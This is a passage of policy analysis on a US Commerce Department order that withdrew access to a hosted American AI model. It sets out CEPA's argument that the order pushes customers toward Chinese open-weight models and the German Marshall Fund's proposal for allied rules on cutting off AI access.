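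Chinese open-weight models are the obvious alternative for a customer who mainly fears losing access, because neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a copy the customer has already downloaded. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order helped Chinese competitors for this reason, and adds that many Chinese models have fewer safeguards than Fable 5. If customers move to them, the United States loses the sales and can no longer ask the provider to watch for misuse.

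The German Marshall Fund proposes that the United States and its allies agree on common rules for access and settle disputes before anyone cuts off a model. It says that no credible control on advanced AI can work without countries such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Controls on chips do depend on these countries, but the Commerce Department showed in June that it could withdraw a hosted American model without their help. Allied governments would therefore have to offer Washington something in return for a say in such decisions. Chip-making equipment is one of the few things they have that American developers cannot easily replace.
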